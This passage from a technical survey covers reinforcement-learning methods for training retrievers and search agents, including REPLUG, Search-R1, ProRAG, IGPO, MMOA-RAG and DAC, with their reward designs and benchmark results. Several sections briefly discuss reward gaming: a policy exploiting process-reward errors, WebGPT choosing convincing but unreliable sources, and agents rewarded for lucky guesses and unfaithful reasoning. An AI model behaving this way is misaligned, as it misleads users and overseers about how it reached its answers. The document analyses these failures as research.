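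In a student project at Stanford, PPO with a value network failed to improve a retriever. The reward was the similarity in meaning between the generated and reference answers, measured by a sentence encoder. Over 300 steps, the average reward stayed around 0.41. The students suspected that gradients weren't reaching the retriever properly, that the reward was a weak signal, and that the value network's predictions were unreliable.

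The problem was clearer in an earlier stage of the project, which rewarded the retriever for ranking labelled passages highly. The retriever chose from only 128 passages and nearly always put the right one in its top three, so almost every attempt earned close to the full reward. The project is only weak evidence against PPO because so many other things could have gone wrong, including a simple bug.

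### Training on one passage at a time

Other methods use a language model to score individual passages, then train the retriever on those scores with an ordinary differentiable loss, which avoids sampling lists.

#### Copying a reader's preferences

In Shi and colleagues' REPLUG, a frozen language model measures how much each passage helps it predict the correct text. The retriever takes its 20 highest-scoring passages and turns their similarity scores into a probability distribution $P_R$ with a softmax. The language model reads each passage separately and assigns a probability to the correct text $y$, and a second softmax turns these probabilities into a distribution $Q$. Training minimises

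$$\mathrm{KL}\big(P_R(d\mid x)\,\|\,Q(d\mid x,y)\big),$$

which moves the retriever's preferences towards the language model's. Both distributions cover the same 20 passages, and $P_R$ is a smooth function of the retriever's scores, so no sampling is necessary.

Across eight GPT-2 and GPT-3 models, retrieval improved text prediction by an average of 4.7% with the original retriever and 7.7% with the trained one. Training the retriever made less difference to answers on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, where OpenAI's Codex scored 68.3% without retrieval, 71.4% with the original retriever and 71.8% with the trained one.

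REPLUG scores each passage alone, so, like the utility formula in the first section, it doesn't measure how passages work together. It also rewards a higher probability for the correct text, whether or not the model would have answered correctly. This may be why it added less than 0.1 points on average in HARR's experiments.

#### Training on relevance ratings

*Reward-RAG* (Nguyen, Chin and Tai, 2024) trained an RLHF-style reward model on ratings from a language model instead of human annotators. GPT-4o rated passages for about 9,000 questions as not relevant, moderately relevant or highly relevant. An 8B Llama model learned to predict these ratings and then scored the top 50 passages for each of 100,000 questions. Passages scoring above a threshold became positive examples and the rest negative ones.

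The retriever trained on these examples with a *contrastive loss*,

$$\mathcal L=-\log\frac{e^{s(q,d^+)}}{e^{s(q,d^+)}+\sum_{d^-}e^{s(q,d^-)}},$$

which raises the score of the positive passage $d^+$ relative to the negative passages $d^-$. The reward model sorts the training data once, and the retriever never explores, so this is supervised learning despite the borrowed vocabulary.

On Natural Questions, the retriever's nDCG rose from 41.7 to 60.0, the highest among the models of similar size in the comparison. But the retriever started as an encoder with no supervised training, and on HotpotQA and the fact-checking dataset FEVER it still scored well below the best of those models.

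The method rewards relevance rather than whether a passage helps answer the question, and a relevant passage isn't always useful. The ratings are also uncertain. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o agreed on only 61.3% of them, and in a check on 50 queries, GPT-4o's accuracy was 0.70 with one prompt and 0.83 with another.

Better relevance ratings may not lead to better answers either. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, GPT-4 scored 83.9% without retrieval and 64.5% with Nguyen and colleagues' retriever. It scored 82.8% with a standard combination of retrievers, so retrieval itself didn't cause the drop, though differences in prompting may have contributed.

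#### Labelling passages by their answers

Zhou and Chen's method, R3, keeps the contrastive loss but labels passages by the answers they lead to. Before training, a frozen Llama3-8B answers each question 100 times, with a different passage each time. A passage is positive if the response contains the reference answer and negative otherwise.

Generating answers throughout training would be slow, so R3 then uses the probability the reader assigns to the reference answer. Suppose that, before training, this probability was at most 0.30 with any negative passage and at least 0.20 with any positive one. R3 labels a newly retrieved passage positive if it gives 0.35 and negative if it gives 0.15. It ignores a passage that gives 0.25, because positive and negative passages overlapped in that range.

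R3's retriever searches with its latest parameters during the second half of training, so the negatives include its current mistakes. Searching this way would normally require new passage vectors after every update. HARR freezes the passage vectors, and REPLUG rebuilds its index every 3,000 steps. R3 first searches an index of the words in each passage, which doesn't depend on the retriever's parameters, and then computes new vectors for only the top 20 passages.

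| Dataset | Original retriever (%) | R3 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 42.2 | 47.8 |
| TriviaQA | 62.0 | 65.8 |
| HotpotQA | 39.1 | 47.1 |
| PubHealth (fact-checking) | 63.5 | 69.5 |
| ARC-Challenge (science, multiple choice) | 56.9 | 59.2 |

These gains average about five points, several times those of HARR and RRPO, but the experiments differ in ways that favour R3. R3 trained a separate retriever for each dataset for 80 epochs, starting from an older, smaller type of encoder. Its score is also more lenient than exact match, since a response only has to contain the answer. No experiment compares R3 with HARR under the same conditions. Replacing R3's contrastive loss with REPLUG's KL loss produced early gains that soon levelled off.

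Like REPLUG, R3 evaluates each passage separately. It also needs short reference answers, because the probability of a long answer doesn't reliably indicate whether the model would write an equally good one.

R3's labels reflect one reader's preferences, and how well they transfer to other readers depends on the task. With three other language models and one passage per question, the trained retriever improved eight of nine question-answering results but lowered accuracy on PubHealth by 2.0 to 3.4 points. Zhou and Chen found that during training, transfer on PubHealth improved at first, then steadily declined while accuracy with the original reader kept rising.

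## Training the reasoner to search and answer

Reward can also train the reasoner while the retriever stays fixed. The reasoner then learns when to search, what to search for and when to stop. The gains have generally been larger than those from training a retriever.

### WebGPT

Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) at OpenAI built an early system of this kind, *WebGPT*, by training GPT-3 to answer questions with a text-only web browser. The model issued commands, such as running a Bing search, following a link or quoting an extract from a page. It then wrote an answer from the question and the quoted extracts, which became the answer's references. Most questions came from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations, so they had no short reference answer to match.

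Nakano and colleagues first trained the model to imitate about 6,000 human demonstrations. People then compared pairs of its answers, and the researchers used about 16,000 of these comparisons to train a preference reward model, which took the question, the answer and the references as input. They used its scores to train the answering model with PPO, with a KL penalty for moving away from the imitation-trained model. They also used the scores for *best-of-n*, in which the model answers a question $n$ times and returns the answer with the highest score, without further training.

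Compared with the imitation-trained model's answers, people preferred the best-of-64 answers 68% of the time and the PPO-trained model's answers 58% of the time. These are gains of about 0.75 and 0.32 on the reward model's scale, where a difference of 1 means a 73% preference. Combining PPO with best-of-64 did little better than best-of-64 alone.

Nakano and colleagues suggest several reasons why best-of-64 did better than PPO. Sixty-four attempts use far more compute and visit many more websites, and the reward model can choose among them after they are finished. The reward model was also trained mostly on answers from the imitation-trained model and from best-of-n, so its scores may have been less reliable for PPO's answers. Because the result compares one attempt with 64, it doesn't show that reinforcement learning trained the model badly.

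The references made the annotators' work easier, because checking whether a source supports a claim is simpler than checking whether the claim is true. But judging answers by their references also rewards a model for choosing references that annotators find convincing. On one test question, WebGPT answered that the power of thought can make a wish come true, and quoted an unreliable source.

### Search-R1

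Jin and colleagues dropped both the demonstrations and the preference reward model. Search-R1 uses the loop of reasoning, searching and reading described in the first section, with three passages per search. Markers in the text show where each query or answer begins and ends. If the model writes neither a query nor an answer, the software adds a sentence to tell it that the action was incorrect. The rollout ends when the model answers or reaches the action limit.

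The only reward is exact match on the final answer, with nothing extra for good formatting, searching or finding the right passages. The table shows exact match averaged over seven benchmarks. The two trained models start from Qwen2.5 base models.

| Method | 7B (%) | 3B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| One search, no training | 30.4 | 27.0 |
| Reinforcement learning without search | 27.6 | 22.9 |
| Search-R1, trained with PPO | 43.1 | 30.3 |

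The models in the middle row were trained on the same questions but without a search engine, so learning to search added about 15 points to the 7B model's score and 7 to the 3B model's. The 3B model hardly improved on the hardest multi-step questions. It scored 4.9% on MuSiQue, compared with 4.7% for a single search without training, which fits Deng and colleagues' observation that this model tended to search only once.

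The 7B model's responses became shorter over the first 100 training steps as it dropped filler text. After that it searched more often, and the reward rose much faster. The reward has no term for searching, but rollouts that included a search were correct more often, so training made searching more likely.

### Why outcome reward is sparse

Exact match gives every wrong answer to the Burma question a score of 0, whether the attempt found two of the three facts or only passages about temples.

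*Process vs. Outcome Reward* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) lists three drawbacks of outcome rewards. As in GRPO, a late mistake counts against the good steps before it. The model also gets no feedback until it finishes a rollout, and because feedback is so infrequent, it needs more questions and training steps.

Groups in which every rollout gets the same reward are also common, and they give GRPO no training signal. Huang and colleagues checked 768 groups of five rollouts saved from short training runs. In 332 groups (43%), all five answers had the same F1 score, and in 183 of those every score was 0.

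### Ways to reward each step

#### A trained process reward model

Wang, Zhao and Dou (2026), in *ProRAG*, trained a process reward model for search and combined it with a reward for the final answer. The policy was Qwen3-8B, and training had four stages:

1. The policy learned a step-by-step format by imitating reasoning that GPT-4o had written for MuSiQue questions.
2. A tree search explored many continuations for each of 728 questions. Where the tree branched, GPT-4o compared two possible next steps and chose the more logical one. The process reward model learned from 8,255 of these pairs.
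3. The policy trained on its own best steps, meaning those that the process reward model scored above a threshold in rollouts with a correct answer.
4. GRPO trained the policy on 10,000 further questions.

Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o judge the steps because flawed steps can have high success rates in the tree search, which are like those in *Math-Shepherd*. Human annotators agreed with GPT-4o on 96% of 50 sampled pairs.

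In the last stage, every token in a step gets the advantage

$$A=A^{\text{out}}+\beta A^{\text{proc}},$$

where $A^{\text{out}}$ compares the rollout's final reward with the group's, and $A^{\text{proc}}$ does the same for the step's own score. ProRAG averaged an F1 of 49.2 over five benchmarks, against 46.7 for Search-R1. But ProRAG also had two stages of supervised training, so a fairer test of the process reward is to change only its weight.

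| Weight $\beta$ | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average F1 | 46.7 | 48.3 | 49.2 | 47.7 | 47.1 | 46.8 |

The process reward added 2.5 points at the best weight and almost nothing at a weight of 0.9. Wang and colleagues attribute the decline to errors in the process reward model. A policy can also learn to exploit these errors.

The ProRAG paper argues that the process reward helps most on long chains of reasoning, but its results don't seem to support this. It cites MuSiQue, where ProRAG scored 34.1 and Search-R1 29.5. However, the policy already scored 32.5 on MuSiQue after the first stage, before any reinforcement learning, probably because that stage used MuSiQue questions. In a separate test, training this first-stage policy further gave a MuSiQue score of 32.8 with the process reward and 32.4 without it. The largest gap, 51.7 against 34.8, was on PopQA,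 whose questions usually need one search.

#### Preference pairs from branching searches

Zhang and colleagues' method, ReasonRAG, prepares all its step rewards before training. GPT-4o attempts each question in many ways, branching at intermediate steps. The score of a partial rollout depends on $k$ simulated continuations,

$$Q_t=\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}v_i\,\alpha^{n_i},$$

where $v_i$ is the F1 of the final answer, $n_i$ is the total number of steps and $\alpha$ is at most 1. With $\alpha=0.9$, a correct answer scores 0.73 after three steps and 0.59 after five. When two possible next steps have different scores, they form a preference pair. The policy then trains on these pairs by *direct preference optimization* (DPO), which makes the preferred step more likely relative to the rejected one, without a separate reward model or new rollouts.

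Preferring short rollouts can reward guessing. After the first Burma search, one branch might ask who Naratheinkha's father was, while another answers "Pagan dynasty" straight away. If both end with the right answer, the second scores higher, even though no passage it retrieved has named the father.

Zhang and colleagues collected 13,289 pairs from 4,603 questions and trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on them. The table shows F1 averaged over five benchmarks.

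| Training | Questions | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 32.8 |
| Imitating the preferred steps | 5,000 | 32.0 |
| Outcome reward | 5,000 | 28.9 |
| Outcome reward | 10,000 | 39.9 |
| Search-R1 | 90,000 | 40.7 |
| ReasonRAG | 5,000 | 42.3 |

ReasonRAG did slightly better than Search-R1 with about one-eighteenth as many training questions, but that comparison doesn't account for the computation used in GPT-4o's tree search. Oddly, training with outcome rewards on 5,000 questions made the model worse than no training, while doubling the number of questions added 11 points. The smaller run may have had too few updates. Training the model to imitate the preferred steps didn't help, so copying GPT-4o can't explain ReasonRAG's result.

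The *ProRAG* paper lists ReasonRAG 6.9 points below its own method. The ReasonRAG scores are identical to those Zhang and colleagues published for the older Qwen2.5 model, so they probably don't come from a run with Qwen3-8B.

#### The change in the probability of the right answer

*Information Gain-based Policy Optimization* (IGPO; Wang, Dai et al., 2025) derives step rewards from the policy itself. After each search, it measures the probability the policy would assign to the reference answer if it had to answer at that point. The search's reward is the increase in this probability.

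Descriptions of the formula differ. *A$^2$TGPO* (2026) gives it as the change in probability, adjusted for the length of the answer. Zhao, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval, Reward, and Training Protocols*, give it as the change in the logarithm,

$$r_t=\log\pi_\theta(a^*\mid h_t)-\log\pi_\theta(a^*\mid h_{t-1}),$$

where $a^*$ is the reference answer and $h_t$ is everything in the rollout up to step $t$. The choice affects which search gets more credit, as these invented probabilities for the Burma question show.

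| Point in the rollout | Probability of "Pagan dynasty" | Change | Change in logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 0.05 | – | – |
| After the first search | 0.40 | 0.35 | 2.08 |
| After the second search | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.69 |

IGPO needs only the reference answer, and it can give rollouts different rewards even when all of them fail. However, a passage can raise the answer's probability just by containing the answer. The Narathu passage names the Pagan dynasty, so the first search might get nearly all the reward and the search for the missing link very little. The measure also depends on how good the policy's probabilities are. *TIPS* takes them from a teacher model instead.

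Some step rewards score the decision to search rather than the search results. *HiPRAG* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues) adds a bonus for the share of steps at which the agent searched when it needed to or didn't search when it already knew the answer. Unnecessary searches fell from over 27% in earlier systems to 2.3%.

### Rewarding evidence coverage

Huang and colleagues compared several step rewards under the same training conditions. They built 14,000 training questions from known relations between Wikipedia entities, such as a king and his father, and recorded which passage supports each relation. This lets a program, rather than a language model judge, check which required facts an agent has found.

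They tested three signals:

- *Coverage* is the share of required facts whose passages the agent has retrieved.
- *Dependency-aware coverage* counts a fact only once the facts it depends on have been counted.
- *Answer match* is 1 once any retrieved passage contains the final answer, and 0 until then.

The first Burma search still has a coverage of 0.67, but its dependency-aware coverage is only $1/3\approx0.33$, because the dynasty doesn't count until the agent has identified the father.

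The reward for each search is the increase over the highest value so far, so finding the same passage again earns nothing. If a second search found the missing link, the rewards would be as follows.

| Signal | First search | Second search |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| Dependency-aware coverage | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Answer match | 1 | 0 |

All three add up to 1, but they divide the credit very differently. (The last row assumes that the Narathu passage contains the exact words of the answer.)

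#### A bonus for the rollout or credit for the query

The same signal can enter training in two ways. The *scalar* method adds a quarter of the total to the final reward, and GRPO then computes one advantage for the entire rollout:

$$R_i=\mathrm{F1}_i+0.25\sum_t e_{it},$$

where $e_{it}$ is what search $t$ earned in rollout $i$. The *local* method leaves the final reward alone. It compares what each rollout's search earned with what the other rollouts earned at the same step, and adds the result only to the tokens of the query:

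$$A_{\text{query}}=A^{\text{out}}+0.5\,\frac{L}{|Q|}\,\ell_{it}.$$

Here $\ell_{it}$ is the standardised search reward, $|Q|$ is the number of tokens in the query, and $L$ is the number of tokens in the whole search command, including the query.

Suppose five rollouts all answer the Burma question wrongly with an F1 of 0. In one of them the first search earns 0.67, and no other search in the group earns anything. Its standardised reward is 1.79. If the search command is twice as long as the query, the successful rollout gets these advantages:

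| Method | First query | Later reasoning | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome only | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Scalar | 1.79 | 1.79 | 1.79 |
| Local | 1.79 | 0 | 0 |

The scalar bonus makes the good query more likely, but also the wrong answer. A smaller bonus wouldn't help here, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation and the 0.25 cancels out.

#### Results

Huang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with each combination. Outcome-only training gave an average F1 of 51.25 over seven benchmarks.

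| Signal | Scalar | Local |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 52.64 | 54.34 |
| Dependency-aware coverage | 52.82 | 52.96 |
| Answer match | 52.66 | 53.51 |

Local credit for plain coverage did best, scoring 3.09 points higher than outcome-only training. The gain was 4.81 points on multi-step questions and 1.23 on single-step ones.

To test whether the credit has to reach the right query, they shuffled it among rollouts of the same question. F1 fell from 54.34 to 52.22 with coverage as the signal, and from 53.51 to 50.39 with answer match. They also tried giving local coverage credit only where the final answers tied, which is where outcome reward provides no training signal. F1 was 52.07 in that case, compared with 54.02 when they gave credit only where the answers differed. Breaking ties was therefore a small part of the benefit. This makes sense because the searches in tied groups often received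 equal credit too. Dependency-aware coverage separated the rollouts in only 63 of the 332 tied groups mentioned above.

The smaller differences in the table may be noise. Plain and dependency-aware coverage gave different values in only 310 of 7,680 training rollouts, yet the two local versions ended 1.38 points apart. Each score also seems to come from a single training run, and every comparison uses the same outcome-only run. If that run scored low by chance, all the step rewards would look better than they are. The evidence is stronger for local coverage credit than for the other versions because its lead is larger, it beat the baseline on all seven benchmarks, and shuffling the credit removed most of the gain.

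Huang and colleagues also ran the outcome-only and local-coverage models on 1,200 separate questions with known evidence. Local credit raised average coverage from 27.5% to 32.0%, with almost the same number of searches (2.55 per question instead of 2.45). When the two models had found the same share of the evidence, their answers were about equally good, so local credit apparently helped the model find more evidence but not use it better.

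### A controlled comparison of rewards

Zhao and colleagues reached a less favourable conclusion about step-level methods. They implemented four GRPO-based methods in the same code and trained with each on the same 9,000 multi-step questions. The first two were Search-R1's outcome reward and IGPO. The third, *GiGPO*, compares actions that different rollouts took in similar situations. The fourth, *Tree-GRPO*, starts new branches from the middle of existing rollouts and compares how the branches end.

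The table shows average exact match on five benchmarks. Zhao and colleagues describe the "native" format for search commands as consistent with the models' earlier training. The other format is Search-R1's.

| Model and format | Outcome only | GiGPO | IGPO | Tree-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, native | 49.49 | 47.23 | 49.12 | 44.63 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, native | 45.20 | 44.58 | 33.77 | 41.81 |
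| Qwen3-8B, Search-R1 | 42.40 | 45.44 | 42.87 | 44.87 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Search-R1 | 39.60 | 41.21 | 38.13 | 41.26 |
| Qwen2.5-7B base, Search-R1 | 45.52 | 43.54 | 29.70 | 40.53 |

The outcome reward did best in three of the five settings, but its average over all five tied with GiGPO's at 44.4. IGPO almost matched the outcome reward on Qwen3-8B but failed badly on the base model, which ended up searching once per question. Zhao and colleagues think a weaker model's probability for the right answer is too noisy to serve as a reward.

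The rankings can also change with batch size. In the fourth setting, outcome reward came third with a score of 39.60 at a batch size of 32. When Zhao and colleagues raised the batch size to 64, its score rose to 44.93, which put it first. That gain is larger than most of the differences between methods.

The methods also led to different search behavior. On 2,000 questions with known evidence, Zhao and colleagues compared each trained Qwen3-8B model's queries with those the untrained model would have written at the same point. The outcome-trained model's queries found 37% of the supporting documents, compared with 42% for the untrained model's, but returned fewer documents that had already been retrieved. GiGPO raised the share from 40% to 50% and searched least, 1.67 times per question. IGPO searched most, three times per question, and 40% of what it retrieved was repeated. Rewarding every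 search seems to encourage more searches, including ones that add little.

### Training questions without evidence

Many search agents, including Search-R1 and ProRAG, were trained on a 2018 copy of Wikipedia. Zhao and colleagues found that this copy lacks 295,331 of the supporting documents listed in three multi-step datasets. For 3,321 of their 9,000 training questions, it was missing evidence that the questions' creators had used.

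The outcome-trained agent answered 1,697 of these questions correctly in at least one of its eight rollouts, so they could do harm. If it had always failed on them, GRPO would have made no update.

| Result on the 3,321 questions | Questions | Effect of the outcome reward |
|---|---|---|
| Never correct | 1,624 | none, all rewards are 0 |
| Correct in some rollouts | 866 | an update |
| Correct in all eight rollouts | 831 | none, all rewards are equal |

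Suppose the passage about Naratheinkha's father were missing, and two rollouts guessed "Pagan dynasty" while the other six kept looking or replied that the evidence was insufficient. GRPO would give the two guesses an advantage of 1.73 and the other six −0.58. Training would make everything in the guessing rollouts more likely, including their useless queries and the decision to answer without evidence. It would also make the more careful behaviour less likely.

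Not all of the 1,697 successes were guesses, because an agent can miss the listed document and still find the same fact elsewhere. In one of Huang and colleagues' examples, an agent never retrieved the listed passage about a historian's career but found his employer in the introduction to the same article. Zhao and colleagues therefore say only that the reward for these questions may largely reflect memory.

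To measure the harm, they added the missing documents and retrained all four methods on Qwen3-8B. They also tried removing the 3,321 questions instead. All scores below are exact match on the repaired collection. The middle column gives a range because they trained on the remaining 5,679 questions with each collection.

| Method | All questions, original collection | Answerable questions only | All questions, repaired collection |
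|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome only | 43.7 | 45.8–46.1 | 49.5 |
| GiGPO | 44.1 | 45.8–46.0 | 47.2 |
| IGPO | 43.7 | 46.8–47.9 | 49.1 |
| Tree-GRPO | 42.6 | 44.0–44.9 | 44.6 |

Every method improved when it trained without the third of questions that lacked evidence, so those questions were harmful. Repairing the collection made them useful and added 2.1 to 5.8 points in total. Zhao and colleagues conclude that a complete collection matters more than the choice of algorithm. This holds for the three best methods, which ended within 2.3 points of each other, but Tree-GRPO trailed the outcome reward by 4.9 points.

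The repair also affects earlier results. With the original collection, the four methods scored within 1.6 points of each other, and outcome reward ranked third instead of first. ProRAG's lead of 2.5 F1 points over Search-R1 was measured on the 2018 collection, so it might differ on a complete one.

### Do the two studies conflict?

Huang and colleagues found that step rewards help, but Zhao and colleagues found no consistent benefit. Missing evidence can't explain the disagreement, because Huang and colleagues' training questions all have evidence in their collection, and Zhao and colleagues compared the rewards on the repaired collection.

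A better explanation is that the studies gave the training algorithm different information. Coverage measures which required facts a search found. GiGPO and Tree-GRPO only redistribute credit from final answers, so they lack this information. IGPO adds the policy's own estimate of the right answer, which can be poor. None of Zhao and colleagues' methods checks the retrieved passages against a list of evidence, so their results don't contradict the gain from coverage.

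Answer match, like IGPO, uses only the reference answer, yet its local version gained 2.26 F1 points. Perhaps checking whether a passage contains the answer is more reliable than using a 7B model to estimate the answer's probability. Or the gain may depend on the model, since Huang and colleagues tested only Qwen3-4B. They also cite an earlier paper, *An Empirical Study on Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning-Search Interleaved LLM Agents* (2025), as finding limited gains from intermediate retrieval rewards.

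The small effect is another reason for caution. Local coverage credit raised exact match by 3.4 points, from 39.22% to 42.63%, while changing the batch size moved one of Zhao and colleagues' scores by 5.3 points. Testing coverage credit in their five settings, with repeated runs, would show whether the gain is reliable. These benchmarks may also understate the value of step rewards, because agents usually answer after two or three searches, which leaves little credit to divide among steps.

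For now, outcome reward on questions with complete evidence is the sensible default. Local coverage credit is the most promising addition where a dataset lists the required facts, but few datasets do.

### Right answers and faithful reasoning

A rollout is *faithful* if the retrieved evidence and the stated reasoning led to the answer. Exact match doesn't test for this. As the first section explained, it gives full marks to an agent that skips the father or answers from memory. It also gives them to one that finds two of the three facts and assumes that Narathu was the father. The *ProRAG* paper calls right answers from flawed steps "process hallucinations". The 831 questions that Zhao and colleagues' agent always got right without the listed evidence suggest that such answers are common. The outcome-trained agent's weaker queries also suggest this, since its reward never depended on finding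 the supporting documents.

Step rewards fix only part of this problem. Coverage would give less credit to the agent that assumes the missing link, but it rewards finding a passage even if the model doesn't use it. ReasonRAG could even score that agent higher because its rollout is shorter. A process reward model that takes both the reasoning and the passages as input, such as PRO-Step's, could penalise the assumption about Narathu. However, an agent might remember the answer, happen to retrieve all three passages and write a flawless argument from them. An evaluator given only the text could not distinguish this rollout from a faithful one, because the text would be the same.

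Telling them apart requires changing the evidence and rerunning the model, for instance after editing the Narathu passage to name the Konbaung dynasty. If the agent still answers "Pagan dynasty", that passage probably didn't determine its answer. If it switches to "Konbaung dynasty", it is following the evidence, although an exact-match reward would score that answer 0.

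## Training the retriever and the reasoner together

A retriever trained with a fixed reasoner learns to retrieve what helps that reasoner. If the reasoner is then trained further, its queries and its use of the retrieved text change, so the retriever suits it less well. Training both together avoids this mismatch, but it makes it harder to tell which component was responsible for a reward, and each component's task changes as the other learns.

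### One reward for two components

Suppose both components train on exact match for the Burma question. The table shows the reward that each of them would get.

| | Reasoner handles the evidence well | Reasoner handles it badly |
|---|---|---|
| Passages contain all three facts | answers "Pagan dynasty": 1 | answers "Konbaung dynasty": 0 |
| Link to the father is missing | replies that the evidence is insufficient: 0 | guesses "Pagan dynasty": 1, or "Konbaung dynasty": 0 |

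When the retriever and the reasoner are both rewarded only for a correct final answer, the retriever gets a reward of 0 for a successful search if the reasoner misreads the passages. If the passages lack a fact needed to link the evidence, a careful reasoner gets 0, while one that guesses correctly gets 1.

The retriever's problem is mostly noise. A rollout's probability is the product of both components' probabilities, so with enough rollouts the shared reward gives each component the correct gradient for their average score. But more rollouts don't help the careful reasoner, because guessing earns more reward, as it did on the training questions without evidence.

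The value of good retrieval also depends on the reasoner. If the reasoner answers correctly 30% of the time with sufficient passages and 10% without them, good retrieval adds 0.2 to the average reward. If its success rate with sufficient passages rises to 80% and the rate without them stays at 10%, the same retrieval adds 0.7. This is an example of *non-stationarity*, where the reward for an action changes because another component has changed. Fresh rollouts reflect the change, but a value network's forecasts and any stored labels that mark passages as helpful can lag behind it.

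### MMOA-RAG

Chen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Retrieval-Augmented Generation through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained three components at once on a shared reward. Their pipeline, MMOA-RAG, searches in a single round:

1. A query rewriter splits the question into sub-questions.
2. A dense retriever finds passages for them.
3. A selector reads ten candidate passages and lists the numbers of those worth keeping.
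4. A generator answers from the selected passages.

One Llama-3-8B model serves as the rewriter, the selector and the generator, with a different prompt for each. The retriever stays fixed because it is hard to treat as a reinforcement learning agent, so the selector is the closest component to a trained retriever.

After supervised training on each role, multi-agent PPO trains the rewriter, selector and generator together, with a value network and a KL penalty. Each role's reward is the F1 score of the final answer minus a penalty for its own errors. The rewriter loses 0.5 for writing more than four sub-questions, the selector loses 1 for repeating a document or breaking the format, and the generator loses 0.5 for an overlong answer. If the answer is perfect but the rewriter wrote six sub-questions, the rewriter receives 0.5 and the other two roles receive 1 each. The penalties concern only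 form, so the selector's only feedback on whether it chose useful documents is the F1 score, which also depends on the other two roles.

The table shows exact match before and after reinforcement learning for three versions of the pipeline. 2WikiMultihopQA is another set of multi-step questions.

| Trained components | HotpotQA (%) | 2WikiMultihopQA (%) | AmbigQA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriter, selector and generator | 33.04 → 36.15 | 38.50 → 41.52 | 32.60 → 34.75 |
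| Selector and generator | 32.18 → 34.85 | 37.97 → 40.57 | 32.35 → 33.90 |
| Rewriter and generator | 32.78 → 35.89 | 37.89 → 41.01 | 31.50 → 33.50 |

Reinforcement learning improved every version by 1.6 to 3.1 points. The full pipeline scored highest, 1.6 to 2.2 points above the best competing method on each dataset. But the selector added only 0.3 to 1.3 points to its final score, and the gain from reinforcement learning was about the same with or without the selector.

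Chen and colleagues also left one role at a time out of the reinforcement learning. Training all three worked best. Leaving out the selector did the least harm, and they suggest this is because the generator learns to ignore irrelevant passages by itself. But the roles share parameters, so training two of them presumably changes the third. These ablations don't compare training the roles simultaneously with training them one after another.

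### Separate rewards for searching and answering

In *Cross-Agent Learning Signals Enable Coordinated Role-Decomposed LLM Training*, Park, Cho and Lee (2026) introduced DAC, a method that divides a search agent into two roles, each with its own reward. The *searcher* writes queries and decides when to stop, and the *generator* answers from the passages found. The dense retriever is again fixed, so both roles are parts of the reasoner.

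The generator may abstain if it judges the evidence insufficient. Let $s$ be 1 if the evidence is sufficient, $a$ be 1 if the answer is correct, and $v$ be 1 if the generator abstains, with each being 0 otherwise. The rewards are

$$r_{\text{searcher}}=s(1-v),\qquad r_{\text{generator}}=sa+(1-s)v.$$

| Evidence | Generator's response | Shared exact match | Searcher | Generator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
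| Sufficient | right answer | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Sufficient | wrong answer | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Sufficient | abstains | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Insufficient | abstains | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Insufficient | wrong answer | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Insufficient | lucky guess | 1 | 0 | 0 |

This design no longer penalizes the searcher when the generator misreads evidence, nor does it reward the generator for guessing. The searcher still loses its reward when the generator rejects sufficient evidence, which Park and colleagues intend as a way to steer it towards evidence that the current generator can use. They also run the generator after every search and give the searcher each change in its reward as step-level credit.

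#### Too much abstaining

Abstaining can become too attractive. Suppose the evidence is sufficient with probability $p$, and the generator answers correctly with probability $c$ when it is. Answering earns $pc$ on average and abstaining earns $1-p$, so answering pays only if

$$p>\frac{1}{1+c}.$$

A weak generator with $c=0.5$ should therefore abstain unless it estimates at least a 67% probability that the evidence is sufficient. When it refuses unnecessarily, the searcher also loses its reward for a good search.

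Park and colleagues counter this by also training the generator on sufficient evidence with three irrelevant or weakly related passages added. The evidence is still sufficient, so only a correct answer earns a reward. Without these examples, the average exact match of Qwen3-8B fell by 2.6 points.

#### Results and the sufficiency check

With abstention switched off for testing, DAC averaged 42.3% on seven benchmarks with Qwen2.5-7B, against 39.6% for the best version of Search-R1 that Park and colleagues tried. With Qwen3-8B, the scores were 47.2% and 45.6%. To separate the effect of reading from that of searching, they gave DAC's generator the passages that Search-R1 had found. The generator scored 41.0% with Qwen2.5-7B and 46.8% with Qwen3-8B, so better reading accounts for about half of DAC's gain with Qwen2.5-7B and about three quarters with Qwen3-8B.

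They also changed the searcher's reward but not the generator's. Rewarding the searcher for a correct answer lowered the average score by 1.6 points, and rewarding it for sufficient evidence alone lowered it by 2.2. It is uncertain which reward is worse, because the sufficiency reward lost 8.8 points on Bamboogle, which has only 125 questions. Averaged over the other six benchmarks, the answer reward lost 1.5 points and the sufficiency reward lost 1.2.

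The weakest part of the method is its test for sufficient evidence. In training, evidence passes if any retrieved document contains the reference answer. The first Burma search would pass if the Narathu passage contains the words "Pagan dynasty", although nothing yet connects Narathu to Naratheinkha. A generator that noticed the gap and abstained would get 0, while one that assumed the link would get 1. Park and colleagues acknowledge that the check can accept accidental matches and miss evidence that is worded differently. A list of required facts, like the one used for coverage rewards, would fix the Burma case.

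In the main experiments, one model serves as both retriever and reasoner. Training a separate set of added parameters for each role gave slightly worse results early in training but better results by the end, which suggests that the two tasks eventually interfere with each other.

### One policy that searches and evaluates

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *OASES*, make sharing a model part of the method. After each search, the policy receives a different prompt that asks it to answer the original question from the evidence so far. If $\gamma_t$ is the score of that answer after search $t$, the search earns

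$$r_t=0.5\,(\gamma_t-\gamma_{t-1}).$$

The final answer's reward is its own score, as usual. The policy also trains on the intermediate answers, with each answer's score $\gamma_t$ as its reward, so it keeps learning the evaluation task as its searches change. PPO with a value network updates the policy on both kinds of rollout.

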